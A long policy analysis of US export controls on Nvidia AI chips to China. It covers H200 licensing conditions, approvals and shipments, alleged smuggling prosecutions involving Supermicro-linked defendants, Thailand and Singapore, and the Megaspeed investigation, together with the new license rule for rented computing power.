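Independent testing is the best-verified license condition. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there, and have no financial interest in any party to the sale beyond its fee. It chooses a representative sample from each shipment and confirms that the chips are no more powerful than the license application states. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time. The testing guards against an exporter shipping chips more powerful than the H200, but it doesn't check what the buyer does with them.

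The conditions about the buyer depend largely on the buyer's own statements. The exporter must describe the recipient's physical security and pass on a description of how the recipient screens customers, but the rule sets no minimum standard for either. An inspector could check these descriptions on site by looking at doors, cameras and visitor logs, but the rule does not require a visit before or after delivery. BIS commits only to "routinely confirm" the relevant certifications by any method it thinks appropriate.

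Remote users are the hardest to verify. A Chinese cloud company's list of them could include almost every business that rents the chips, and it may be out of date within weeks. Applicants submit the list when they apply, and the rule sets no schedule for updating it. Recipients that rent out computing power must also promise not to pass on model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, to anyone they have not disclosed, unless BIS authorizes it. Because weights are files, an inspector could find every H200 in its rack without knowing that someone had copied a model trained on them.

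BIS expected the policy to bring in 100 more license applications a year and add 28.3 hours of paperwork in total, or about 17 minutes per application. Agencies often calculate such figures by formula, so this one may not reflect how much work BIS expected applicants to do. Still, 17 minutes seems too short to gather evidence about a foreign cloud provider's customers.

### What BIS approved and what arrived

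By mid-May, the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, but Nvidia had delivered none, according to a Reuters report relayed in Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. The buyers had held back after guidance from the Chinese government. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told Congress on July 14 that there had been "minimal exports" so far. He was referring to both mainland China and Hong Kong, according to Quaggin (2026) in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*.

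Deliveries began in earnest only that summer. ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 chips by late August, according to Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. China's state planning commission approves each purchase separately and requires companies to keep most of their US-licensed allowance outside the mainland, largely in Hong Kong. About 600,000 H200s were in storage there by early November, according to two unnamed people cited in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters report.

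The estimate of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in licensed sales to China of the H200 and related chips for the quarter that ended on October 25, and much less for the previous quarter. Spread over 600,000 chips, $2.4 billion would be $4,000 each. Reuters' own figures imply that an eight-chip server sold for roughly $300,000 in mainland China a year earlier, or more than $37,000 per chip, including the rest of the server. So either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of the stock as sold, or some of it came through other sellers, or the estimate is too high. If the estimate is right, nearly all of the chips must have reached Hong Kong in the four months after Kessler's testimony.

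On November 17 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company was no longer shipping H200 chips to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the sales as chief executive, lost the post that month but had returned to Nvidia by November 27, according to Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*. The policy could therefore change again.

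Two days after Kress's announcement, Representative Brian Mast used a power under the Export Control Reform Act to publish licensing records that are normally confidential. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS approved more than 879,000, about a quarter. The approvals date from December 2025 to May 2026 and cover both Nvidia and AMD chips. The entries are labeled "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), so they don't show that any chips were delivered. If every approved chip shipped, the volume cap would require US customers to have received about 1.76 million chips of the same models, a figure BIS could check against the exporters'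 records.

Tencent got approval for 150,000 chips, twice the limit Reuters had reported in May, and Baidu for 43,000 and BYD for 4,000, all that they had asked for. Alibaba got 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 it wanted. These four companies account for over 30 percent of the approved chips, and all four are now on a Pentagon list of companies with alleged links to China's military. Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* reports that only Tencent was on the list when BIS approved the sales. Being on the list does not by itself make a company a military end user under the EAR, but it is an obvious reason to look harder at how the company uses the chips.

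### Whether anyone can verify the terms

Kessler defended the policy in January, arguing that sales "under controlled conditions" would strengthen the American technology industry (Financial Express, *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, 2026). In November the Commerce Department answered criticism by pointing to the extra requirements on applicants, and Nvidia emphasized its strict conditions and limited volumes (Goel, *Trump admin cleared over 879k AI chip sales to Chinese firms*).

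Licensing can help verification because a licensed sale gives BIS the buyer's name, the quantity, a laboratory certificate and an export filing, whereas a smuggled server leaves no such records to check against. Licensing also gives BIS some leverage after delivery, because a company like Alibaba, which received permission for less than a tenth of what it sought, may still hope to get the rest. This is much the same bargain as in 2004, and it weakens when sales stop.

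Liza Tobin, a former China director at the National Security Council, said she had "a ton of concerns" about whether the Commerce Department and Nvidia were doing enough to ensure that buyers followed the license terms. Her comment appears in Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips*, which summarizes a New York Times investigation. Times reporters visited the addresses of two approved buyers, New Matrix and Maginfra, and found empty offices that people nearby had never seen anyone use. The Times also reported that people behind New Matrix had ties to companies under US restrictions, and that Maginfra shared staff and patents with Inspur, which the United States has blacklisted. Both companies were supposed to build the chips into servers for other users, whose identities were unclear.

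An empty office does not prove diversion, because a company may do its real work elsewhere. But a pre-license check should find this sort of discrepancy, and here reporters noticed it rather than a technical team. The House committee went further and alleged that Nvidia's applications relied on possible smuggling fronts. Chris McGuire, another former National Security Council official, questioned in Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms* whether the Commerce Department had done any serious security review. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three unnamed people who said that Kessler had pressed staff to speed up the approvals. That allegation, if true, would help explain how such buyers won approval.

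The stock in Hong Kong is probably the most urgent test. US export law has treated Hong Kong as part of China since 2020, so the chips there have already been exported, and selling one to a different Chinese company would be an in-country transfer that needs a license. The incentive to resell is considerable, because the price of an H200 server on the mainland tripled in the year to October. An inspector could learn a lot by counting crates in a few warehouses, but could not yet check the promises about security and remote users because the crated chips are not in use.

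The Chinese government has reportedly worried that H200s could contain hidden vulnerabilities, partly because the chips pass through the United States, where a laboratory tests them, on their way to China. This route therefore makes China less willing to admit them. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry promised unspecified countermeasures after BIS tightened its rules in November. China could easily refuse end-use visits in response.

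BIS could then set 60-day deadlines again, as it did in 2022. Those deadlines worked partly because the threat of listing was credible, and it would be less credible against the H200 buyers. Putting Tencent or Alibaba on the Entity List would disrupt American suppliers and a good deal of diplomacy, and it would punish the company for its government's refusal to allow checks.

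## Prosecutions over servers diverted through Southeast Asia

When a company applies for a license to sell to China, BIS at least learns who the buyer is. The servers in the main criminal cases of 2025 and 2026 moved without a license, and most went through countries where an ordinary local buyer did not need one. Until the rule of November 19, 2026, a Thai-owned company in Bangkok could order hundreds of AI servers from California without a license application, so BIS had nothing that might prompt a pre-license check. The seller was responsible for finding out whether the company would keep the servers. Most of what follows comes from prosecutors and remains an allegation, except where a defendant has pleaded guilty.

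### Chips bought inside the United States

In December 2025, federal prosecutors in Houston announced Operation Gatekeeper, which concerned chips that had American buyers on paper. According to the Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*, Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty on October 10, 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. More than $50 million in funding came by wire transfer from China. Agents seized more than $50 million worth of chips across the whole operation, not only from Hsu's deals, so subtracting that amount from $160 million would not show how much left the country.

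Prosecutors also charged Fanyue Gong, who owns a technology company in New York, and Benlin Yuan, who runs the Virginia subsidiary of a Beijing IT company. Gong's associates allegedly told sellers that the chips were for customers in the United States or in countries that needed no license, then relabeled them and described them in export paperwork as ordinary computer parts. Yuan allegedly helped organize inspections of the relabeled goods for a Hong Kong logistics company and discussed a false story to get detained equipment released. The court set Hsu's sentencing for February 18, 2026, with a maximum of ten years in prison. In late January, Gong and Yuan were in custody awaiting further proceedings.

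An end-use check abroad would not have helped here, because most of the declared buyers were American. The seller could ask questions, and customs officers could compare the export filing with the goods, but the filing's accuracy depended on the honesty of the person who completed it. In May 2025, the last month of Hsu's shipments, BIS issued guidance telling sellers to look for red flags in domestic orders too.

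In a Florida case, prosecutors allege that Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li used a sham real estate company in Tampa to send Nvidia chips to China through Thailand and Malaysia (Fortune, 2026). About 400 A100s, an older model than the H100, allegedly reached China between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped two other shipments, one of ten supercomputers with H100s and one of 50 H200s.

### The servers sold to Company-1

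The largest case became public on March 19, 2026, when a federal court in Manhattan unsealed an indictment of three people connected to Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), a California company that builds servers with Nvidia's chips. Yih-Shyan Liaw was a co-founder, board member and senior vice president. Ruei-Tsang Chang managed the company's Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun was an outside broker. The indictment does not name Supermicro, which is not a defendant.

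The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes a scheme that resembled an ordinary sale. A Southeast Asian company, which the indictment calls Company-1, ordered servers in its own name. Supermicro often assembled them in the United States, shipped them to its site in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1. A logistics firm then repacked them for China, though nobody had a license to send them there. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say that at least $510 million of US-assembled servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

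Those weeks ended around May 15, when the AI Diffusion Rule would have taken effect for most exporters. That might explain the hurry, though the Justice Department did not make this connection in its statement.

According to Nonproarchive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment, Supermicro's compliance team put shipments on hold and began audits as Company-1's orders grew. Liaw and Chang allegedly got the holds lifted. Chang is also accused of arranging for a "friendly" auditor, managing the auditors' access, and helping to produce false leases that made Company-1 appear to have enough data center space. When Supermicro audited a warehouse in August 2025, the auditors allegedly saw replicas of servers that were already in China. The Justice Department alleges that the defendants staged thousands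 of these non-working replicas.

BIS carried out its own inspection, a post-shipment verification, in December 2025. Prosecutors say Sun and another broker prepared some of the same replicas for it, and that security cameras recorded them doing so. The indictment also alleges that Sun lied to the Commerce Department officer during the inspection, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. The Justice Department calls this an attempt to pass the inspection and does not say whether the officer was deceived.

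The seller's and the government's checks thus shared a weakness, because both depended on counting equipment that the suspects had laid out. Random sampling does not help if every item on the list has a convincing replica. To detect the replicas, an inspector would have to switch on some machines or read the serial numbers of the chips inside. AI servers lose value quickly and earn money only when they are running, so keeping large numbers of them in a warehouse was itself a warning sign. Replicas would also have been hard to pass off in a working data center, where an inspector can expect heat, noise and a large electricity bill.

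Timing mattered even more. The BIS visit in December took place about seven months after the alleged $510 million surge, so even a perfect inspection could have exposed the diversion but not brought the servers back. The August audit was also too late for those shipments. The holds were the only safeguard applied before delivery, and if the indictment is right, they failed because people with an interest in the sale could get them lifted.

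Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026 to conspiring to violate export controls, conspiring to smuggle goods, conspiring to defraud the United States, and obstructing justice. *假伺服器掩護真走私*, from the Taiwanese news site udn, reports that his sentencing is set for September 8, 2027, that Liaw denies guilt and that Chang had not appeared in court. *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026) reports that Liaw's trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027, after his lawyer disclosed that Supermicro had received a grand jury subpoena. Supermicro says that it has cut ties with all three men and that an independent investigation found its current senior managers knew nothing of the scheme.

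Bloomberg's *US Said to Suspect Nvidia Chips Smuggled to Alibaba Via Thailand* (2026), citing people familiar with the matter, reported in May that Company-1 is a Bangkok-based company with a key role in Thailand's national AI effort, and that Alibaba was among several final customers. Blockport's *Three Tied to Super Micro, OBON Indicted in Nvidia Chip Case* names the Thai company as OBON. Its headline is misleading, because US authorities had charged neither OBON nor Alibaba as of May 8. Alibaba denied any business relationship with Supermicro, OBON or the brokers, and said it did not use restricted Nvidia chips in its data centers. The suspicion is unproven, but it is awkward for BIS, which has approved H200 sales to Alibaba.

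### An order that the sellers stopped

A few days after the New York indictment, prosecutors in Atlanta charged Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English with conspiring to send servers to China through Thailand. According to the Department of Justice's *Chinese national and two U.S. citizens charged with conspiring to smuggle artificial*, English ordered 750 servers for about $170 million in October 2023 on behalf of a Thai company. Of these, 600 contained chips that needed a license for export to China. The department alleges that English signed a certification that the servers were not going to China, and that he paid more than $20 million toward the order in January 2024.

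The order failed during a compliance review. English asked the seller to copy Zheng and Kelly on its emails. The seller noticed that Zheng's company was in China and found it "odd" that nobody from the Thai buyer was on the thread. In February the chipmaker tried and failed to verify the end user in Thailand. English tried again in April with a second Thai company, an order for 500 servers and another signed certification, but that deal also failed.

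The sellers were Supermicro and Nvidia, which had alerted law enforcement, according to The Daily Signal's account of the complaint. Nvidia told CRN that the complaint showed "our due diligence process works well" (*US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*). That is a fair claim about these two orders, but they cannot show how many other attempts succeeded. The suspects were also careless. In messages quoted by prosecutors, English said he had faked material about his company, and Zheng warned Kelly not to mention China.

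The Thai scheme and the Company-1 scheme allegedly began at Supermicro at about the same time, in October 2023. Both involved a Southeast Asian buyer and false statements about the end user. The Thai scheme was stopped when an employee asked an obvious question about an email. Compliance staff also had doubts about Company-1, but a board member was allegedly on the buyer's side. Nvidia's own attempt to verify the Thai buyer also seems important, since it did not depend on the server maker's salespeople. The Justice Department's account of the New York case mentions no such check by Nvidia on Company-1.

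*Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026), a brief from the Washington think tank FDD, states its conclusion in its title. I would conclude, a little more narrowly, that self-policing can work against outsiders but is a weak safeguard when a senior person at the seller wants the deal.

The Justice Department announced criminal complaints against the three men on March 25, 2026. Police had arrested Zheng three days earlier, and the other two had surrendered.

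### Fraud charges in Singapore

Singapore's courts do not enforce US export law, so the Singapore police have used the country's own fraud law. In February 2025 they arrested nine people in raids and charged three of them: Aaron Woon and Alan Wei, of the Aperia group of companies, and Li Ming, who controlled the company Luxuriate Your Life. The alleged victims are the companies that sold the servers.

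The case depends on what the defendants told suppliers about who would use the servers. Prosecutors say that between November 2023 and February 2025, Wei, Woon and Aperia's finance chief, Jenny Lim, falsely told Dell, Supermicro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chips case: 4 firms charged*. Li allegedly told Supermicro that his company would hold the servers and lease them out. Police have seized about S$1 million from bank accounts and blocked the sale of a house worth about S$55 million (roughly US$42 million).

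A fifth defendant, Shi Bingzhe, appeared in court on November 12, 2026 to face 41 charges, according to The Business Times' *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case in Singapore*. Two companies he helped run bought 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions totaling more than US$100 million, according to the charge sheets cited in Fakti's *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore*. If Aperia had told its suppliers it would keep those servers, each sale would contradict that statement.

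It is unclear how many advanced chips were involved. If the total was only a little over $100 million, the average server cost about $110,000, well below the usual price of a machine with eight H100s. Some may have had fewer or weaker chips, which fits the authorities saying only that the servers "may" have contained Nvidia chips. It is also unclear where the servers ended up. At the time of the first charges, K Shanmugam, the minister for law and home affairs, said they had gone to Malaysia and that Singapore did not know for certain whether they had gone further (CNA's *2 men charged with fraud over alleged movement of Nvidia chips*).

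The checks described in the charges were only written promises, but they gave Singapore grounds to prosecute. Lying to a supplier to obtain a server is illegal there, even if reselling it might be legal. A signed end-user statement can therefore expose a smuggler to prosecution in a country where US agents cannot make arrests.

Wei and the three Aperia companies will contest all the charges, their lawyers said in a July statement quoted by The Straits Times. The lawyers described the deals as commercial transactions that had to comply with the rules of several countries. The first four defendants had not entered pleas as of July 1, according to The Standard's *Singapore police say AI chip fraud suspects face additional fraud*. Shi and his two companies are due back in court on January 4, 2027.

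Taiwan has also begun to prosecute, indicting nine people in August 2026 over an alleged scheme to export AI servers, according to Prior (2026), *Super Micro (NASDAQ: SMCI) Stock Price Slides*.

### How many chips have reached China

Customs records don't include smuggled chips, so any total has to be inferred from indirect evidence. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, in a June 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Their evidence included press reports of particular deals, and the wide range is probably more reliable than the median.

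The Financial Times made a narrower estimate, based on sales contracts, company filings and people who knew of the deals, that about $1 billion worth of Nvidia's AI processors reached China in three months of 2025. The Next Web's *The dummy server and the chip war* repeats the figure. If an eight-chip server costs $300,000 to $500,000, $1 billion buys roughly 2,000 to 3,300 servers, or 16,000 to 27,000 chips. At that pace, smugglers would move about 65,000 to 105,000 chips in a year, within the think tank's range for 2024 but below its median.

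The court cases offer a rough minimum for the number of chips diverted. At the same prices, the $510 million in servers that allegedly went to China in the spring of 2025 would contain about 8,000 to 14,000 chips, about as many as ByteDance had received under license by late August 2026. The Financial Times estimate covers three months beginning in April 2025, so this one alleged channel could account for half of it. Company-1 may have dominated the trade, but it is more likely that the newspaper's estimate was low. Company-1's entire $2.5 billion in purchases would contain between 40,000 and 67,000 chips, but prosecutors have not said publicly that all of them went to China.

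Official descriptions of the number of servers vary. In the Justice Department's national press release, an FBI official spoke of "hundreds of servers", though according to the same release the defendants staged thousands of replicas. The New York prosecutors' version, the Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, quotes the same official as saying "significant quantities".

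Nvidia has disputed that smuggling is significant. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters in Taipei that there was no evidence of any diversion of AI chips. The company has also argued that data centers built from smuggled products are a losing proposition, because it services and supports only authorized ones. The lack of support is a reason to doubt how well smuggled chips work at scale, and it may lower their value to a Chinese AI company. But it is weak evidence that few chips are smuggled, since buyers were evidently willing to pay for them. Patel reports a further defense, that Nvidia cannot see where hardware goes once it leaves authorized channels. If so, the company is also poorly placed to say that little of it is diverted.

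### What set the investigations going

| Case | Checks on the buyer | What prompted the investigation | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation Gatekeeper | Sellers' questions and export paperwork | Not stated in the announcement | Hsu and his company pleaded guilty in October 2025; Gong and Yuan charged |
| Company-1 | Supermicro's holds and audits; a BIS post-shipment verification | Not stated in the Justice Department's press releases | Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026; Liaw denies guilt; Chang has not appeared |
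| Thailand orders | Signed certifications; reviews by Supermicro and Nvidia | The two companies alerted law enforcement | Three men charged in March 2026 |
| Singapore | End-user statements to suppliers | An anonymous tip | Five people and six companies charged |

None of the four cases is known to have begun with an end-use check. Shanmugam said the Singapore inquiry came from a tip, not a US request. The Business Times links the case to the US investigation into whether the Chinese AI company DeepSeek obtained restricted chips through third countries. Both accounts could be true, because press attention to DeepSeek in early 2025 may have prompted the tip.

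Operation Gatekeeper included an undercover operation at a New Jersey warehouse, according to a news summary by The Gentle Light, and the authorities had also detained some of the equipment. Neither fact shows how the investigation started.

The dates suggest that a BIS check was not decisive even in the New York case, the only one where it might have been. The indictment was filed on March 17, 2026, about three months after the inspection. By then prosecutors had evidence about encrypted messages, payments through New York banks and sales going back two years. Export investigations usually take years, so agents were probably already investigating Company-1 when the officer visited. Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that his agents had "helped obtain" the indictment (Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*), but that does not settle whether the check was decisive.

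None of the four cases clearly began with shipping data either, and sales data can mislead. Singapore accounted for 22 percent of Nvidia's billings in one quarter, which drew suspicion, but a Singaporean minister told Parliament in February 2025 that products physically delivered there made up less than 1 percent of Nvidia's revenue. Companies often pay for servers through a Singapore office and have them delivered elsewhere. Export filings show declared destinations, so diversion after delivery, as in the New York case, will not appear in them.

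The four prosecutions do not show that end-use checks catch nobody. A check that leads BIS to refuse a license or list a company may never result in a criminal case, and prosecutors choose cases in which they have messages, money and a defendant they can arrest. Still, the four cases are consistent with what the Commerce Department told GAO for its 2004 report, that no closed case had started with such a visit.

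Checks may be more useful once officials suspect a violation. An officer with a tip can ask to see machines running instead of counting boxes. A suspect who prepares a false display for an official also creates new evidence and risks further charges, as Sun's guilty plea illustrates. Such checks require staff who are free to follow up, and Kessler told Congress that his enforcement officials already had more leads than they could handle.

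## Megaspeed and the control of rented computing power

The smuggling cases concern servers that allegedly ended up inside China. US officials have suspected Megaspeed, a Singapore company that buys Nvidia chips and rents out their computing power, of sending chips there too. Reporters have also found signs that Chinese companies used Megaspeed's data centers in Southeast Asia over the internet. Megaspeed denies breaking the law, and by late November 2026 neither the United States nor Singapore had announced charges against it. Proving that it sent chips to China would take different evidence from proving the remote use, and until that month it was unclear whether US law forbade the remote use.

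### From $33 million to $3 billion in a year

Megaspeed dates from 2015 and took its present name in March 2023, according to *What is Megaspeed?*, a Reuters profile in Khaleej Times (2026). Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*, citing a 2025 New York Times investigation, traces the company to 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud-computing firm with state investors. Swiftdata, another Singapore company, was formed in October 2023 and now owns all of Megaspeed.

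Megaspeed's assets rose from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, and its revenue from nothing to $294 million. The Times put its Nvidia purchases at about $2 billion. At $300,000 to $500,000 for a server with eight chips, that would buy 4,000 to 6,700 servers, or 32,000 to 53,000 chips. A buyer with no record before October 2022 and very large orders afterward fits two of the red flags that BIS published in May 2025, but most of Megaspeed's growth had already happened by then.

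The Chinese technology company Alibaba provided some of the money through its Singapore subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions, which lent to Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, in 2024. Speedmatrix pledged its entire business as security. The Financial Times reported the loan, according to the Reuters article *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). The loan gives Alibaba a strong interest in the business that held the chips, but it does not show that Alibaba used them.

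### The inspections of 2024 and 2025

The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024, after it noticed suspicious activity while monitoring chip sales. The date comes from a joint statement the Commerce and Justice Departments issued in November 2026, summarized in The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026).

In September 2024 a BIS official visited a Megaspeed data center in Malaysia because of doubts about the quantity it was buying. Three people who knew about the inspections told The New York Times that Nvidia equipment there was still in its original boxes. According to *لغز Megaspeed هل وجدت الصين طريقاً سرياً إلى رقائق إنفيديا*, an Arabic summary of the Times report, the officials worried that someone would ship the boxes elsewhere after the inspection. They also suspected that some chips had already gone to China but had no conclusive proof. Equipment can stay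 boxed for innocent reasons, such as a hall that is not ready. An officer could check this by recording the serial numbers and returning a few months later to see whether those machines were running.

In February 2025, Singapore's police and customs service began their own inquiry into several companies that had bought servers and sent them through Singapore to Malaysia. They investigated whether the servers had then gone elsewhere, contrary to the companies' declarations. No foreign government had asked for the inquiry, according to a Ministry of Home Affairs statement in The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences* (2026).

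In May 2025 Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. On June 24, BIS agents and Singaporean officers carried out a post-shipment verification. Alice Huang, whom the US departments described as Megaspeed's chief executive, was present. The police interviewed her the same day and impounded her passport. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list that month.

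The Singapore ministry said it first learned of US interest in Megaspeed through the June check. The Times had reported that US officials took their concerns to Singapore, Malaysia and Nvidia after the 2024 visit. The officials may have spoken to a different Singaporean agency or not named a company, but if the ministry is right, two governments were investigating the same firm for months without sharing information.

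Neither government gave the result of the June check when it described the visit in November 2026. In a reply to a Bloomberg article, Megaspeed claimed that inspections by BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia over six months had confirmed there was no evidence of illicit transfers, according to NDTV Profit's *Megaspeed Responds As Illegal Operations Allegations Surface Over Ex-Executive's Nvidia Ties*. The claim is doubtful at least for the Malaysian ministry, which said on November 13, 2026 that Speedmatrix "has never been cleared" of wrongdoing, according to The Korea Times' *Malaysia probes Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion* (2026).

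Its location also limited what the June check could find. It apparently took place in Singapore, and the servers under investigation had only passed through there on their way to Malaysia. Agents in Singapore could examine invoices and question the chief executive, but they would have had to go to the data centers to find the machines. The visit evidently did not end the suspicion, since the Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation.

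The police concluded in February 2026 that they had too little evidence that Huang had committed offences over the declarations. They gave her a stern warning for supplying inaccurate information that played down her role, and Singapore barred her from returning. The inquiry into Megaspeed and six other people continues, and none of the six has been in Singapore since it began. The police have also lacked records from abroad. The server maker Supermicro gave "limited cooperation", and the ministry complained that repeated requests to the US Justice Department and the FBI had produced little.

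Earlier in 2026, Indonesian police searched the office of Megaspeed's local subsidiary at the FBI's request. A senior Indonesian official, speaking on condition of anonymity, told The Straits Times that police found racks that seemed never to have been unpacked, but no AI chips (*Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary*, 2026). The official alleged that most of Megaspeed's Nvidia hardware had gone to Indonesia and that much of it had then gone to China, possibly by private jet.

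Private jets are unlikely to have been the main route. A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms, so even half of Megaspeed's purchases would weigh at least 260 tonnes and take perhaps a hundred flights by a large business jet. The claim about Indonesia is also hard to reconcile with the company's accounts, since Speedmatrix in Malaysia held assets of about $2.14 billion at the end of 2024. Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said there was no evidence that Megaspeed's hardware had left his country, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. Either at least one of these claims is wrong, or the servers went through more than one country.

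### November 2026

The case became front-page news after reports in late October that US authorities suspected Megaspeed's Huang of helping China get around the chip controls. On November 12, Megaspeed announced that it had hired a US law firm to count its chips and assess its compliance. It did not disclose how many chips it owned or what BIS had examined.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained on television on November 13 that the Commerce Department had not yet put Megaspeed on the Entity List. The department added Megaspeed on November 23, together with six linked companies from Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, including Speedmatrix and Apex. These were its first additions to the list since October 2025. Alibaba called the listing of Apex "erroneous" and said Apex had never diverted chips. Megaspeed had said a week earlier that its business was lawful and that Alice Huang had left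 in August 2025.

According to Head Topics' *US-Sanktionen* (2026), former National Security Council official Chris McGuire argued that the listing would have no effect on AI chips because BIS had not attached the foreign direct product rule to it. His point is that foreign-made chips might escape an ordinary listing. However, a separate worldwide BIS rule still brings foreign-made AI chips under US law, and since November 19 BIS has required a license to ship them to Singapore or Malaysia. Even if McGuire reads the listing correctly, the gap therefore looks smaller in practice than "zero effect" implies.

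Physical evidence of a different shipment came out on November 30, when the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte confirmed that a rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, had turned up in a Shanghai data center. Gigabyte had traced the serial numbers to a sample unit it delivered to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, with the required permits and an agreement against resale. The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026) reports that financing documents linked the rack to a Shanghai facility associated with Alice Huang. Gigabyte did not name the customer, so the trace does not establish that Megaspeed handled the rack, and Nvidia had by then stopped selling to Megaspeed. The trace is still firmer evidence than anything public about Megaspeed's own servers, because the serial numbers connect the same machine to both Malaysia and Shanghai.

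### Where the chips are and who uses them

Nearly all of these inquiries have been about location. Even if all of Megaspeed's servers were in their declared place in Malaysia, engineers in Hangzhou, where Alibaba has its headquarters, could log in remotely and train models on them. An inspector could match every serial number without detecting this use.

The Times reported that Megaspeed's data centers appeared to serve customers in China remotely. The company's revenue of $294 million is consistent with a large rental business. At $2 an hour for each H100, a plausible price for 2024, about 17,000 chips in constant use would earn that much in a year. Reselling hardware could have produced the same revenue, so the accounts don't show whether the money came from rentals or resales.

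Renting was attractive because it looked lawful. BIS's 2023 restriction on chips "for an entity" based in China did not specify whether it covered a foreign data center with Chinese customers. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became regular top-ten importers of the chips. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) acknowledges that some of those chips probably went on to China, but questions why anyone would divert them when renting seemed legal. Prosecutions suggest that smuggling continued, probably because a company with the chips in its own building does not depend on a foreign data center operator. According to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*, Senator Maria Cantwell cited reports that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained models on Nvidia chips in overseas data centers in a letter to the commerce secretary on November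 15, 2026.

BIS had previously taken only a limited step against this. In May 2025 it warned suppliers that providing chips to a cloud company that trains AI models for Chinese companies was a red flag for weapons or military-intelligence use, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) explains. A supplier could still ship the chips if it was satisfied that the model was, for example, a shopping assistant.

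### The license requirement in section 744.24

Section 744.24 of the EAR contains the license requirement for rented computing power, which has been in force since November 19, 2026. It applies when a supplier knows that its chips are going to a data center that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of access "to or for" companies from restricted countries. The requirement no longer depends on the purpose of the computing, with one exception for recommendation software.

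That limit is about 750 H100s, but it takes fewer of the newer chips to reach it. Megaspeed's website also offers racks of 72 Blackwell chips, each with a TPP of about 40,000 on Nvidia's published figures. At that rating, 300 chips, or a little over four racks, reach the limit. Megaspeed's reported purchases would be at least forty times the limit.

A company that stays under the limit can still complete large projects, but more slowly. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. On 750 such chips running without interruption, the same run would take about 155 days. A Chinese company might also rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected data centers.

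It is less clear whether the limit applies to each customer separately or to all customers combined. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the limit as applying to access for "a" company from a restricted country, while Holland & Knight refers to such companies in the plural. If ten unrelated Chinese companies each rent 200 H100s from one data center, each is far below the limit, but their combined use is more than twice the limit. The word "aggregate" in the rule supports adding their use together, and a cautious supplier would do so.

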